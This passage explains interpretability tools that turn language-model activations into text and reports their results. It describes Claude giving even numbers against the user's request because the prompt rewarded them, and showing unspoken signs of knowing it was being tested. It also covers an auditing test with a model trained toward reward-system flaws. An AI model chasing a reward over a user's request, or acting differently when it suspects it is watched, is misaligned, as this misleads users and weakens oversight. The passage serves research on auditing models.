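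The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the answer began, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. With a question-answering describer, they would first have had to think of asking about Russian.

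They also looked for signs that Claude knew it was being tested, examining the descriptions at 50 random points in each conversation. Signs appeared in 4 percent of ordinary coding conversations, and in more than 5 percent of conversations on 10 of 16 tests. On 7 of those 10, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. Making the prompts more realistic tended to reduce the signs, as expected, but nobody can check the individual descriptions against what Claude believed.

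Many descriptions contain false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a historical source that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more often right, as were claims that recurred at several points in the text. Reconstruction is only a weak check on whether a claim is true. Removing a false claim often changes the reconstruction error little, but so does removing some true claims.

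A causal test is more convincing. In one experiment, the user asked Claude for an odd number, but Claude could see from the prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of Claude's activations, turned both versions back into activations, and steered Claude with the difference. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did when steered with a random vector. The edit did not name an odd number, so the description had captured something about the reward that influenced Claude's choice.

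Their largest test is harder to interpret. AI agents had to discover why a model behaved strangely. The cause was that the model had been trained on a fictional study about flaws in reward systems. Agents with the new describer could find this cause without access to the training data. But the describer had started as a copy of the model, so it may already have contained information about the study. The test therefore leaves open whether the describer got that information from the activations, though this does not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the cause.

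### What the training data covers

A describer saves researchers from building a new dataset for every concept. For example, they can ask it why a model is about to change its answer, which would be hard to turn into a yes-or-no label. Training the describer still requires labels, though, and their gaps and errors are now in its training data.

One of these errors does not arise with ordinary labels. Bauer and colleagues argue that many LatentQA questions are about details of a prompt that the activations may not contain. Training on these questions can do harm even when the answers are correct, because the describer learns to guess. To replace them, Bauer and colleagues had a language model split a written chain of reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.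 This replacement alone raised the score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Three further changes, including the use of activations from several layers, raised it to 0.435.

More varied data also helps. Karvonen and colleagues compared two training sets of 400,000 examples. One contained only questions with known answers, while 60 percent of the examples in the other were exercises in predicting nearby words. The mixed set gave better results on most tests, although it had far fewer labelled questions. Any text can be used for predicting nearby words, but this training also teaches the describer to reconstruct text, and that shortcut makes its answers hard to trust.

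For a concept that already has labels, a probe is still the simpler choice. The describers that Bauer and colleagues trained on narrow tasks regularly matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. Measuring how often a describer answers a new question correctly also requires labels.

Unnamed concepts remain the hardest case. The describer in the experiment with invented people scored zero on foods and countries it had no words for, and descriptions in ordinary English are also limited by the words available. Natural language autoencoders leave 20 to 40 percent of the variation in activations unexplained. Some of that may be detail that doesn't fit in under 500 tokens, and some may be patterns that no existing words describe. The reconstruction error doesn't show how much is due to each.
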